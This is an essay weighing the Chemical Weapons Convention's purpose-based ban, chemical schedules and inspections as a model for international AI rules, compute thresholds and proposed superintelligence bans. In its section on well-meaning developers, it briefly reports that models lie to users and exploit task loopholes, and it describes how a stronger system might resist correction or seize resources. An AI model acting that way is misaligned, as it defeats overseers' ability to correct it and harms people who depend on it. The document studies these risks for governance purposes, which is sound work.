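# The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules and graded inspections as a model for tiered AI rules

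## The Chemical Weapons Convention in outline, and why people want to copy it for AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and opens the civilian chemical industry to international inspection. Governments began signing it in Paris in January 1993, and it came into force on 29 April 1997. It has 193 parties. The four countries outside it are Israel, which signed but never ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which did neither. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the treaty and has its own inspectors.

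Some researchers and campaigners who want international rules for artificial intelligence now study the Convention as a possible model. They are drawn to its system of checks more than to the ban itself, because the checks vary with the danger and let a very large and mostly harmless industry carry on.

Article I of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* commits every country bound by the treaty (a "State Party") never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. States Parties must also destroy their chemical weapons factories and their chemical weapons, including any they abandoned in another country. Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on its intended use. The definition covers any toxic chemical, and any precursor (an ingredient for making one), that somebody holds for a use the treaty does not permit. It also covers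 munitions and equipment designed to deliver such chemicals.

### Who does what

The Convention binds governments, which in turn bind companies. Each State Party must make the prohibited activities a crime under its own law and set up a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW on its behalf. Every year the state sends the OPCW reports, called declarations, on the relevant chemicals and the sites that handle them. Inspectors from the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, then visit sites to check whether the declarations are accurate. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari put the number of inspectors at about 100, which is small.

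Inspectors report what they find, and States Parties decide what to do about it. An Executive Council of 41 States Parties, elected for two-year terms, considers doubts about compliance and can ask a country to correct problems. The Council is responsible to the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has one vote. The Conference normally meets once a year, passes the budget and elects the Council.

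The Council's 41 seats are divided among regions, and as a rule 16 of them go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) suggest that an AI body might likewise reserve seats or extra voting power for the leading AI nations while keeping the rest of the world represented.

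The OPCW has little power to punish. The Conference can suspend a member's rights, as it did with Syria in 2021, and it can recommend that other countries act together. The most serious cases go to the United Nations, where Russian vetoes in the Security Council protected Syria, as Wasil and colleagues point out.

### Destroying old weapons and watching a lawful industry

The inspectors have two different jobs, one of which is disarmament. Countries with chemical weapons declared their stocks, and OPCW teams watched them destroy everything. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, puts declared stocks at 72,304 tonnes. It reports that on 7 July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the United States, the last declared possessor, had finished destroying its share. It also lists 97 weapons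 factories declared by fourteen countries, of which 74 have been destroyed and 23 are now used for peaceful purposes.

Declared stockpiles may not include all the weapons a state holds. The OPCW could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, and in August 2026 its teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the Assad government had not declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

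The inspectors' other job, monitoring the chemical industry, has no end date. Companies all over the world lawfully make and use substances that could go into weapons, and the OPCW checks that they are still doing only what they claim. By the end of August 2025, its staff had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, compared with 3,518 inspections connected with the weapons themselves.

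Only this work with industry is a serious model for AI. Governments have no declared stockpiles of banned AI models to destroy, and because a model is a computer file, its owner could copy it before destroying it in front of an inspector. An AI agreement would have to deal with something more like the chemical industry, a large, legal and mostly private business whose ordinary equipment a few people might use to cause terrible harm.

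For that business the Convention has several layers of oversight, with a general ban above them and an emergency procedure behind them.

| Layer | What falls within it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| General ban | Any toxic chemical held as a weapon, listed or not | Prohibited everywhere; existing weapons must be destroyed |
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with little or no peaceful use, developed or used mainly as weapons | Strictest declarations and inspections |
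| Schedule 2 | Chemicals useful for making weapons, with some legitimate uses but no large commercial production | Declarations and routine inspections, less strict |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals useful for making weapons, with significant legitimate uses and large commercial production | Lighter again |
| Other chemical production facilities | Plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals | Lightest routine checks |
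| Challenge inspection | Any place in a State Party, declared or not | Short-notice visit when another State Party suspects a violation |

The three schedules are lists annexed to the treaty that determine how closely the OPCW monitors a chemical. An army may not use a poison as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a schedule. Companies may still make Schedule 2 chemicals for legitimate customers.

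Challenge inspections are for suspected violations in places that routine inspections would miss. The accused country cannot refuse one, and only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) can stop it. No State Party has ever requested one, so the OPCW has carried out the procedure only in training exercises.

### Four terms from AI

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts them as the model processes huge amounts of data. **Training compute** is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. More of it has generally produced more capable models, so regulators use it as a rough proxy for risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey, sets out the practical case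 for regulating compute rather than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can notice, governments can restrict access to the specialised chips, and the arithmetic can be counted. However, compute becomes a less reliable proxy over time, because better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given level of ability.

The unit is the **FLOP**, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. BLOOM, an earlier language model, took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of that. FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second and measures a machine's speed rather than the total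 work it has done. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10²⁰ FLOPS as an example of a proposed threshold for large computing clusters. A cluster running constantly at that speed would reach the European threshold in 10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁵ seconds, or a little under 28 hours. Real clusters run below their top speed, so they need longer.

Large training runs mostly happen in **data centres**, buildings full of chips with fast connections between them and heavy power and cooling equipment. The data centre is the natural counterpart of a chemical plant under the chemical treaty, since it has an address, an owner and an electricity bill. Ansari rates power monitoring as good enough today for coarse detection of large sites, and infrared imaging can detect the heat from an undeclared one. The purpose of the computing is much harder to determine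 from outside. Power readings alone cannot distinguish a training run from a climate simulation, and the same chips can run finished models for paying customers.

**Model evaluation** means setting a model tasks, such as finding flaws in software or answering questions that might help somebody build a weapon, and scoring the results. A rule can then depend on what the model is able to do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute as the main trigger because tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers that nobody thought to test for. They would keep broad evaluations as a secondary tool, to show when a compute limit is out of date. A regulator can also count chips before a training run starts, whereas an evaluation needs a model that is already at least partly trained.

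### The proposal, its supporters and its doubters

People who want to copy the Convention for AI argue that nearly everyone who works in chemistry is doing something legal and useful, and that the same is true of AI. Banning the whole technology would lose its benefits, and leaving it unregulated would mean trusting every company and government to behave. The Convention takes a middle course that has lasted almost thirty years. A similar AI agreement would ban a few things outright, require reports on the riskier part of what remains, and send inspectors where the risk is greatest, so most people who build or use AI would never meet an inspector.

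Supporters can also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, which bans a whole class of weapons but has no formal system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union joined it and, as Wasil and colleagues recount, ran a secret germ-weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees until 1991. Other governments learned its size from defectors. This history is a good argument for some kind of inspections, but it doesn't show that inspections modelled on the chemical convention's would catch a hidden AI project, which might need far fewer people.

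The better-known model for AI is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, note that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both held it up as an example. The chemical treaty is clearly a better precedent in one way, because its inspectors spend much of their time at commercial manufacturers of ordinary goods, which have trade secrets to protect, as AI developers do.

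Those who make the chemical comparison want different things from it:

- Campaigners for a pause in AI development, such as Al Ramiah and colleagues, see computing power as AI's precursor, an ingredient that authorities can control before anything dangerous exists.
- Scholars of AI governance, Wasil and colleagues among them, treat the OPCW as one case among several and draw lessons about inspection, voting power and incentives to join.
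- Arms-control specialists such as Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new AI inspectorate organised like the OPCW, with continuous remote monitoring as its main tool and site visits in support.
- Commentators use the OPCW to shame the industry, as in Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, which contrasts inspectors who answer to governments with company staff who do similar work and answer to a board and a chief executive.

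The doubters differ among themselves too:

- Some security analysts reject arms control as a frame for AI altogether, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a "category error" to treat a general-purpose technology as a class of weapons to count and cap.
- Critics of compute thresholds, whose case Ansari reviews, say that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to carry fixed legal limits.
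- Even sympathetic arms-control researchers worry about the fit, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that sarin has no civilian use while one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons.

The objection about counting and capping applies directly to the pause campaigners' proposal, but less to some of the others. The campaigners want a ceiling on the size of training runs, enforced by inspections borrowed from the Convention. The Convention's own rules for industry tightly limit Schedule 1 chemicals but otherwise put no ceiling on lawful output. A company may make as much of a Schedule 3 chemical as it can sell for permitted uses, so long as its government declares the larger sites and allows inspections.

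## A ban defined by purpose, and whether AI rules can have one

The Convention can leave most lawful output uncapped because it bans chemicals according to their purpose rather than by a list of substances. Arms-control specialists call this rule the **general-purpose criterion**, a term unrelated to general-purpose AI. The rule lets a 1993 treaty cover poisons that nobody has invented yet, and drafters of an AI agreement would want a clause that likewise still applies as the technology changes.

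### The test in Article II

The test begins with a very broad definition. Article II of the treaty text published by the OPCW defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". The definition applies regardless of origin, so it includes plant toxins as well as gases made in factories. The test also covers precursors that react at any stage of production.

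All of these are chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for one of four permitted purposes:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as fuels and cleaning fluids
- law enforcement, including riot control

A chemical must be intended for a permitted purpose, and its "types and quantities" must also fit that purpose. A waterworks can keep a few weeks' supply of chlorine, but if it served one village and held enough for a capital city, its government would have to explain why. The type can be wrong even when the amount is small. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* gives the example of police using nerve gas to catch escaping prisoners. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but nerve gas is not a suitable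 chemical for it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits toxic chemicals by default, as Jean Pascal Zanders stresses in *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who holds a toxic chemical needs an exception. There is no exception for retaliation, so even a country under chemical attack may not respond with chemical weapons.

Suppose a military laboratory invents a new nerve agent. Nobody outside the laboratory knows about it, so it cannot be on any list. It can kill through its chemical action, which makes it a toxic chemical, and the laboratory wants it as a weapon, so no exception applies. The Convention therefore bans it from the day it exists, and also bans the work that led to it, since Article I covers development. A drug company that found the same molecule while looking for a painkiller could lawfully keep a small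 sample for research.

The Convention already banned Novichok nerve agents as weapons when one poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, two years before their addition to Schedule 1 took effect. Pearson's *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion* quotes a 2003 warning from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of experts, that without the broad definition of chemical weapons, agents of "novel identity" would be outside the treaty's reach. The board also believed that the number of unscheduled chemicals capable of considerable harm had grown significantly.

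The schedules carry the disclaimer that "these Schedules do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons." In its analysis, the U.S. government nevertheless predicted that most countries would use the schedules to decide what counts as a weapon, and Zanders finds that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the purpose test.

### Hard cases

A defence laboratory may keep a small amount of nerve agent to test its gas masks and suits. The agent is on Schedule 1, the strictest list, but it is not a chemical weapon in this case, because protection is a permitted purpose and the tests require real nerve agent. The quantity must stay small, and the same agent would become a chemical weapon if the laboratory built up enough to fill artillery shells.

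Chlorine is an everyday chemical that became a weapon. Industry makes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, by Zanders' figure, and it is not on any of the treaty's schedules. The negotiators did not believe anyone would choose it as a weapon again after the First World War, and the volume of trade would have made inspection impossible anyway.

They were wrong about its future. On 1 October 2016, a chlorine attack struck the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita. Fact-finders from the OPCW (2022) concluded that the weapon was an industrial chlorine cylinder. A separate investigation team at the OPCW (2026) then found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped it. The cylinder burst near a hospital, and the gas injured 35 people the team could name and affected dozens more.

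The law is simple here. Dropping chlorine on people is not a permitted purpose, so the Convention bans it even though chlorine is not on the schedules. Establishing the facts, however, took more than nine years. The investigation team reviewed over 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples, but it had no authority to rule that Syria had broken the Convention.

The treaty lets police use tear gas on a crowd but bans armies from using it as a method of warfare. It defines a riot control agent, such as tear gas, as an unscheduled chemical that quickly irritates the senses or disables people, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. In February 2025 the OPCW (2025) announced that samples from the front line in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region contained CS, a common tear gas, as an earlier set had in November 2024. In a third report that June, the OPCW (2025) found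 CS in soil and plants near grenades and, at very low levels, on the wreckage of a drone. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes that the inspectors did not say who had used it.

Lawyers have also argued over whether tear gas can ever be a "chemical weapon" under the treaty. The American ambassador Stephen Ledogar told the US Senate in 1994 that it could not, because the treaty defines riot control agents separately. Abram Chayes, Matthew Meselson and Justin Smith of Harvard disagreed in a statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). They argued that tear gas is a toxic chemical because it temporarily incapacitates people, so it has to pass the purpose test like any other. On Ledogar's reading, a country could stockpile tear-gas shells without breaking the law unless it fired them.

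A longer dispute concerned drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl. Russian forces released such a chemical in a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a siege, and 129 hostages died, according to a US State Department statement carried by LatestLY. Russia could say it was enforcing the law, which is a permitted purpose. American officials worried that some countries were using the same exception to hide weapons research.

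On 1 December 2021, the Conference of the States Parties voted 85 to 10 to adopt the *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (OPCW, 2021), under which spraying these chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. The argument concerns the types and quantities of chemicals used. A doctor can give one patient a safe dose of fentanyl, but the safety margin of an aerosol can be very low (OPCW, 2021). A cloud spreads unevenly, people react differently, and the police need it to work fast on everybody.

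The Conference limited its decision to aerosols used in law enforcement, so it does not affect medicine. The Scientific Advisory Board is to keep the science under review. Russia voted against the decision, and Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* observes that the ten opponents may not feel constrained by it. A purpose test needs a body with the authority to settle such disputes, and in this case the decision came nineteen years after the siege.

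### Judging a purpose from outside

Inspectors cannot see what people intend to do with a chemical. A government that wants chemical weapons will say its stock is for pesticide research, and its own officials may be the only people who know otherwise. If the ban depended on intention alone, it would be nearly impossible to enforce.

The types-and-quantities test lets inspectors rule out permitted purposes by looking at what a state holds and how much, without needing an admission of intent. Chayes and colleagues give the example of a stockpile of 105-millimetre howitzer shells full of tear gas. Industry and agriculture have no use for howitzer shells, and police do not use howitzers to control crowds. An army might want a few shells to train its troops to operate in gas, but training doesn't take a stockpile, and any other obvious military use would amount to gas warfare.

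This works best against a traditional military programme with large stores of special munitions. Most countries that sought chemical weapons wanted a reserve for retaliation, which has to stay usable for years. As Pearson points out, Iraq under Saddam Hussein wanted weapons to use at a time it chose. Such a government can rely on readily available chemicals, and inspectors who arrive at short notice may find no stockpile. Terrorists can do the same. In 1998 a British, American and Canadian task force identified 21 industrial chemicals as high hazards, including chlorine and ammonia.

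The OPCW does not try to check everything the treaty bans. In *The CWC Review Conference* (2002), a collection from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Daniel Feakes writes that international inspectors monitor a small fraction of the obligations and national governments are responsible for the rest. Intelligence agencies do much of the work on unscheduled chemicals, which makes governments reluctant to share what they learn. At the time, many countries had passed no law to carry out the treaty. Feakes warned that a country that punishes only the misuse of scheduled chemicals could become a safe haven for people who misuse unscheduled ones.

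The Scientific Advisory Board openly accepted this gap in 2003. It reasoned that some dangerous chemicals will fall outside the schedules wherever the line is drawn, and that some risk is unavoidable if inspections are to stay affordable and acceptable. The Convention therefore combines a very wide ban with much narrower checks. An AI agreement could do the same, and it would be a mistake to reject a purpose clause merely because inspectors could not enforce all of it.

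### Bans on particular uses of AI

Some AI law already depends on purpose. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits several practices. Employers, for example, may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can therefore lawfully use software to detect fatigue in pilots, but not use the same software to detect boredom in clerks. Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

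One of the prohibitions applies to manipulative systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A company can therefore break that rule without intending harm, whereas the chemical treaty has no equivalent rule against holders whose purposes are innocent.

The AI Act also has the opposite default from Article II of the Convention, which bans every toxic chemical and then makes exceptions. The Act allows every use of AI that it does not prohibit or restrict. A harmful application that legislators did not foresee stays outside Article 5 until they add it, though other laws may apply. A treaty that consisted only of schedules would miss a new nerve agent in the same way. The Act also excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which arms controllers would ask about first.

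A treaty could by default ban any AI system capable of causing mass casualties, unless its owner intends it for a listed peaceful purpose and its type and scale fit that purpose. The ban would cover a government that trained a model to design pathogens, even if the method were entirely new. Such a clause seems worth having in any AI treaty because it would place little burden on honest developers, and courts and governments could apply it after the fact even where inspectors had seen nothing.

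In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organisers distinguished between uses of AI, such as putting it in charge of nuclear launches, and behaviours of AI, such as copying itself without permission. A ban on a behaviour applies even if the developer did not intend the system to act that way.

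### Bans on building a kind of AI

Other proposals would ban certain systems entirely. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at essentially every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support.

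Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. They define superintelligence by ability, as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The developer's motives are irrelevant, so even a charity that built such a system to cure cancer would break the treaty.

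Scher and colleagues considered the international protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for an AI treaty and found it too weak. The protocol bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but they note that this wording isn't meant to prevent anyone from making such a device by accident. They think an AI treaty must try to prevent accidents, because humanity might not survive even one involving superintelligence.

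### When the developer means well

The concern about accidents leads to a serious objection to purpose tests for AI:

1. A purpose test clears any project whose aims are peaceful and whose scale fits those aims.
2. The companies that train the most powerful AI systems mostly have peaceful aims, such as selling software or speeding up medical research.
3. A powerful enough system could cause a catastrophe that its developer did not want.
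4. A purpose test could therefore clear the very project that ends in catastrophe.

The first premise follows from Article II. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A similar accident today would not breach the Convention, because nobody would have intended the gas as a weapon. Governments leave that danger to factory safety law, which is tolerable for chemicals because even a terrible leak ends when the gas disperses.

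Scher and colleagues devote most of their argument to the third premise. They defend it by pointing out that nobody can read a system's goals from its weights or edit the weights by hand to give it better goals. Today's models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to stop them. A more capable system with the same faults might resist correction or take control of resources that people need to live.

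Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task, though most put it lower. But even a modest probability is enough for the objection, because a purpose test separates good intentions from bad ones and does nothing about loss of control, which can follow from either.

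A ban on a property of the system, such as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, addresses the objection directly. But nobody can safely test whether a system is able to destroy humanity, and by the time the answer is clear, the ban has failed. The draft therefore provides that unauthorised training that breaks its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The main limit is 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

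This brings purpose back as a legal fiction. The developer may have wanted a better translation program, but the treaty would treat the run as an attempt at superintelligence because of its size. The limit would also cover a lot of work that has already been done without causing a catastrophe. The draft estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, four and five times the limit. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would become dangerous. They deliberately set the number low because a limit that is too high could be fatal, while one that is too low sacrifices only money and useful products. Whether that is a fair trade depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks catastrophe is.

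A clause in Article II of the Convention works a little like a property ban, because it defines a chemical weapons factory partly by what its equipment can make. The definition covers equipment designed to make any Schedule 1 chemical, or any other chemical that could be used as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country. Facilities with a capacity below one tonne are exempt, as is the one small site where a country may make Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes. Apart from such exceptions, an inspector can apply the definition without finding out what the owner intended.

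An AI version would ban abilities for which there is almost no lawful demand. A model specialised in designing nerve agents might qualify, with an exemption for a few defence laboratories. General skill at programming or scientific research would not, because companies all over the world pay for it. But people who fear losing control of AI worry most about that general skill.

A third approach would make the exception depend on evidence of control. The 2025 statement does this by calling for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety. This resembles Article II, with "safe" in place of "peaceful". For now it would work as a complete ban, since there is no agreed method of showing that a superintelligent system would stay under control. The signatories would regard that as the intended result. Their opponents would reply that the world would be giving up large benefits until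 the science was settled. Scher and colleagues, who expect that this could take decades, list the lost benefits among the drawbacks of their own plan.

### One set of weights, any purpose

The other main objection applies even to people with bad intentions, whom a purpose test is supposed to catch. It concerns evidence:

1. Types and quantities reveal a purpose only if lawful and unlawful purposes need different materials or different amounts.
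2. The same model weights can help a hospital and a gang of hackers, so the type of material reveals nothing.
3. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and one copy is enough for either group, so the quantity reveals nothing.
4. The compute that went into training shows roughly how capable a model is, and capability is useful to both groups.
5. Inspectors would therefore have no physical evidence of what a model is for.

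Lena Trabucco, a military law specialist writing for the Hoover Institution, makes a similar point about weapons that use AI. Inspectors could count chemical stockpiles and watch them being destroyed, but algorithms leave few physical traces, and many come from civilian industry.

The second premise is true of a model's weights but much less so of the finished product. A group that wants to attack power stations has to connect a model to hacking tools, give it instructions and probably strip out its safeguards. It may also train the model further on stolen network plans. These steps leave evidence in files, logs and purchase records, and some of that evidence is hard to explain by any peaceful purpose. Article 5 of the AI Act regulates systems in use, where this kind of evidence is available. For example, an employer's emotion-reading software is easy to recognise from its settings and marketing,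 whatever model it uses.

The Convention draws a comparable line between weapons and the general equipment that can deliver them. National Authority CWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, an Indian government guide, explains that munitions count as chemical weapons because of their makers' intent, and the treaty's test is whether they were "specifically designed" to cause harm through toxic chemicals. The U.S. government reads this definition as excluding an ordinary artillery piece, even though it could fire a chemical shell. A general-purpose AI model is more like the gun than the shell. AI rules that followed the treaty on this point would ban a specialised attack system but not the model it is built on.

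A ban defined by purpose would not satisfy anyone who thinks the model itself is too dangerous to have. Chemical shells are hard to make, and a government can keep them away from its guns. With AI, a few people may be able to turn a general model into an attack system quickly, and the evidence may exist only on their own computers.

Chlorine poses the same problem as model weights, because the chemical in a helicopter's cylinder is identical to the chemical in a waterworks. One cylinder is also such a small share of 55 million tonnes that no threshold could have flagged the attack on Kafr Zeita in advance. The ban still made the attack indisputably a crime, and investigators eventually named the air force responsible, although nine years was a long time to wait. A purpose-based AI ban could do the same for attacks that leave survivors, evidence and time for an inquiry, but it would be little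 help against a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.

The amount of compute a project uses might also reveal more about its purpose than the objection implies. If a laboratory declared a project to read X-rays and then used as much compute as the world's largest language models, the mismatch would be suspicious, just as a village waterworks with a city's chlorine would be. Compute is good evidence against a narrow cover story, but it is almost useless against a developer whose declared purpose is a general assistant for every kind of work, because no amount of compute is obviously too much for that. The leading AI companies all describe their products in roughly those terms.

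Even a strict ban on building superintelligence would face this problem with its exceptions. A version of the institute's draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would let a new international agency permit training above the 10²⁴ limit for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, if two-thirds of the agency's executive council agreed. Officials would then have to decide whether a very large training run was really for medicine, and they would need some idea of how much compute medicine requires.

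## How chemicals were sorted into three schedules

Officials who run the Convention's industry checks can usually avoid arguments about purpose because they start from lists of chemicals. The negotiators who wrote the lists had to argue about it first, in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum where governments negotiated the treaty. They were still moving chemicals between lists in June 1992, when the negotiating committee's chairman set out the last compromises in the Conference's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992).

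### Danger and trade

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives criteria for each schedule. They cover both how dangerous a chemical is, as a poison or as an ingredient of one, and how much lawful trade depends on it.

| | Danger as a poison | Danger as an ingredient | Lawful trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | A history as a weapon, or a "high risk" of becoming one | Used in the last stage of making a Schedule 1 poison | "Little or no use" for permitted purposes |
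| Schedule 2 | A "significant risk" | Used in one of the final reactions, or otherwise important for making a poison on Schedule 1 or 2 | Not made in large commercial quantities |
| Schedule 3 | A history as a weapon, or some other risk | Important for making Schedule 1 chemicals or Schedule 2 precursors | May be made in large commercial quantities |

Governments only have to take these criteria "into account". They need not score a chemical or show that it meets every test. The wording on danger also changes very little between schedules. A Schedule 1 poison has properties that "would" enable its use as a weapon, while the verb is "could" for Schedule 2 and "might" for Schedule 3. Chemists might disagree about which verb fits a given chemical. The commercial criteria are easier to apply, since companies know how much of a chemical they produce.

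The criteria for Schedule 1 and Schedule 3 both include, in almost the same words, a chemical's history as a weapon. A chemical with such a history can therefore be placed on the strictest list or the lightest, depending on how much of it industry needs. National Authority CWC lists commercial utility as one of the grounds for selection, along with toxicity and use in past wars.

### Sarin, thiodiglycol and phosgene

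Sarin was easy to place in Schedule 1 because it is a nerve agent that governments developed as a weapon and because industry has no use for it.

Thiodiglycol is harder to classify. Manufacturers use it for water-based inks, dyes and plastics, according to the OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), but it is also a precursor of sulfur mustard (mustard gas). Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the negotiations up to the end of 1989, notes that industry made and used considerable quantities of it. The draft lists from August 1989 record a view that it belonged on Schedule 3. It stayed on Schedule 2, so large-scale lawful use did not automatically mean lighter controls.

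Phosgene killed large numbers of soldiers in the First World War, but it is on Schedule 3 because companies make it in bulk as a raw material for foams, coatings, plastics and medicines. The schedules are not a ranking of poisons, since thiodiglycol gets closer scrutiny than phosgene even though it is listed only as an ingredient and phosgene can kill people directly.

Production volume could outweigh danger for precursors too. Bernauer explains that even a key precursor might have to go on Schedule 3 if industry made enormous amounts of it, because putting it on Schedule 2 would strain the inspectorate's resources or interfere too much with peaceful business. The negotiating record rarely shows which reason mattered more for a particular chemical.

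### Toxins, BZ and chlorine

Some placements make little sense under either question. Schedule 1 includes two natural poisons, ricin from castor beans and saxitoxin from algae. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to leave toxins out because the Biological Weapons Convention already banned them as weapons. Most Western governments replied that the biological treaty had no inspections. The Soviet Union gave way in the second half of 1989, at least for the most dangerous toxins. Some delegations had suggested putting ricin and saxitoxin on the first list as "markers", or examples of the whole class, which is roughly what happened.

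Botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, was on a draft of Schedule 2 until 1992. The chairman removed it because most delegations felt that the two toxins on Schedule 1 were enough to show that the treaty covered toxins. The schedules therefore do not rank poisons strictly by danger, since they list ricin but not the more poisonous botulinum toxin.

BZ is a drug-like agent that disables people by acting on the central nervous system. It moved from Schedule 1 in the 1989 draft to Schedule 2 in the finished treaty. The chairman's note gives no reason for the move, though it acknowledges BZ's "particular risk". BZ in effect has its own tier, because an asterisk next to its entry lowers the threshold at which a country must declare a site to 1 kilogram a year, compared with 100 kilograms for the other two poisons on Schedule 2.

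Chlorine is not on any of the schedules, though it meets the Schedule 3 criteria at least as well as phosgene does. The negotiators could leave it off because the criteria are only grounds for considering a chemical. A government cannot demand that a chemical be added just because it meets them.

### Entries that cover a whole family

Each of the 17 entries on Schedule 3 is a single chemical. Many entries on the other two schedules are families of chemicals that share a molecular core but differ in the atoms attached at one or more positions.

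A family of amino alcohols on Schedule 2 shows how to read such an entry. Its core has two variable positions, and each can hold any of four small groups of atoms. Under the OPCW's annex, every combination counts as listed unless the treaty exempts it. The two positions are interchangeable, so there are four combinations with the same group twice and six with two different groups, or ten in all. The treaty exempts two of them, which leaves eight chemicals, plus their salts.

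Other families are far larger. In the sarin family, one position can hold any of the same four groups, and another can hold any chain or ring of up to ten carbon atoms. Those atoms can be arranged in hundreds of ways, so this single entry covers thousands of chemicals.

According to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's National Authority, an OPCW database contains 35,942 scheduled chemicals, but countries declared only 2,236 of them, or about 6 percent, between 1997 and the end of 2023. The database is incomplete because one Schedule 2 family is defined by a particular bond between phosphorus and a small carbon group, and the rest of the molecule can vary so freely that nobody could list every member.

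Family entries make it much harder to evade the schedules by slightly altering a listed chemical. If a government made a small change to sarin, for example, the new version would very probably be in the family already. Officials do have to check the structure of the molecule, however. Many identify chemicals by their registry numbers, which work like catalogue numbers, but some members of a family have no number. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has therefore warned against relying on the numbers alone to decide what the schedules cover.

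A weapons laboratory can also see from the treaty exactly where each family ends and look for poisons outside it. The Novichok agents were outside all of the families until governments added them to the schedules. An unscheduled poison is still illegal as a weapon, but a factory that makes it does not have to declare it as a scheduled chemical.

Families can also include chemicals that industry wants to trade freely. The OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, a wall chart of the original lists, shows three chemicals exempted from Schedule 2 families, the pesticide fonofos and the two amino alcohols. The 1989 draft gives the scale of commercial production as a reason to narrow the amino alcohol family. It also records an argument about risk, that only certain members were key ingredients of a known nerve agent. It suggests moving the excluded members to Schedule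 3.

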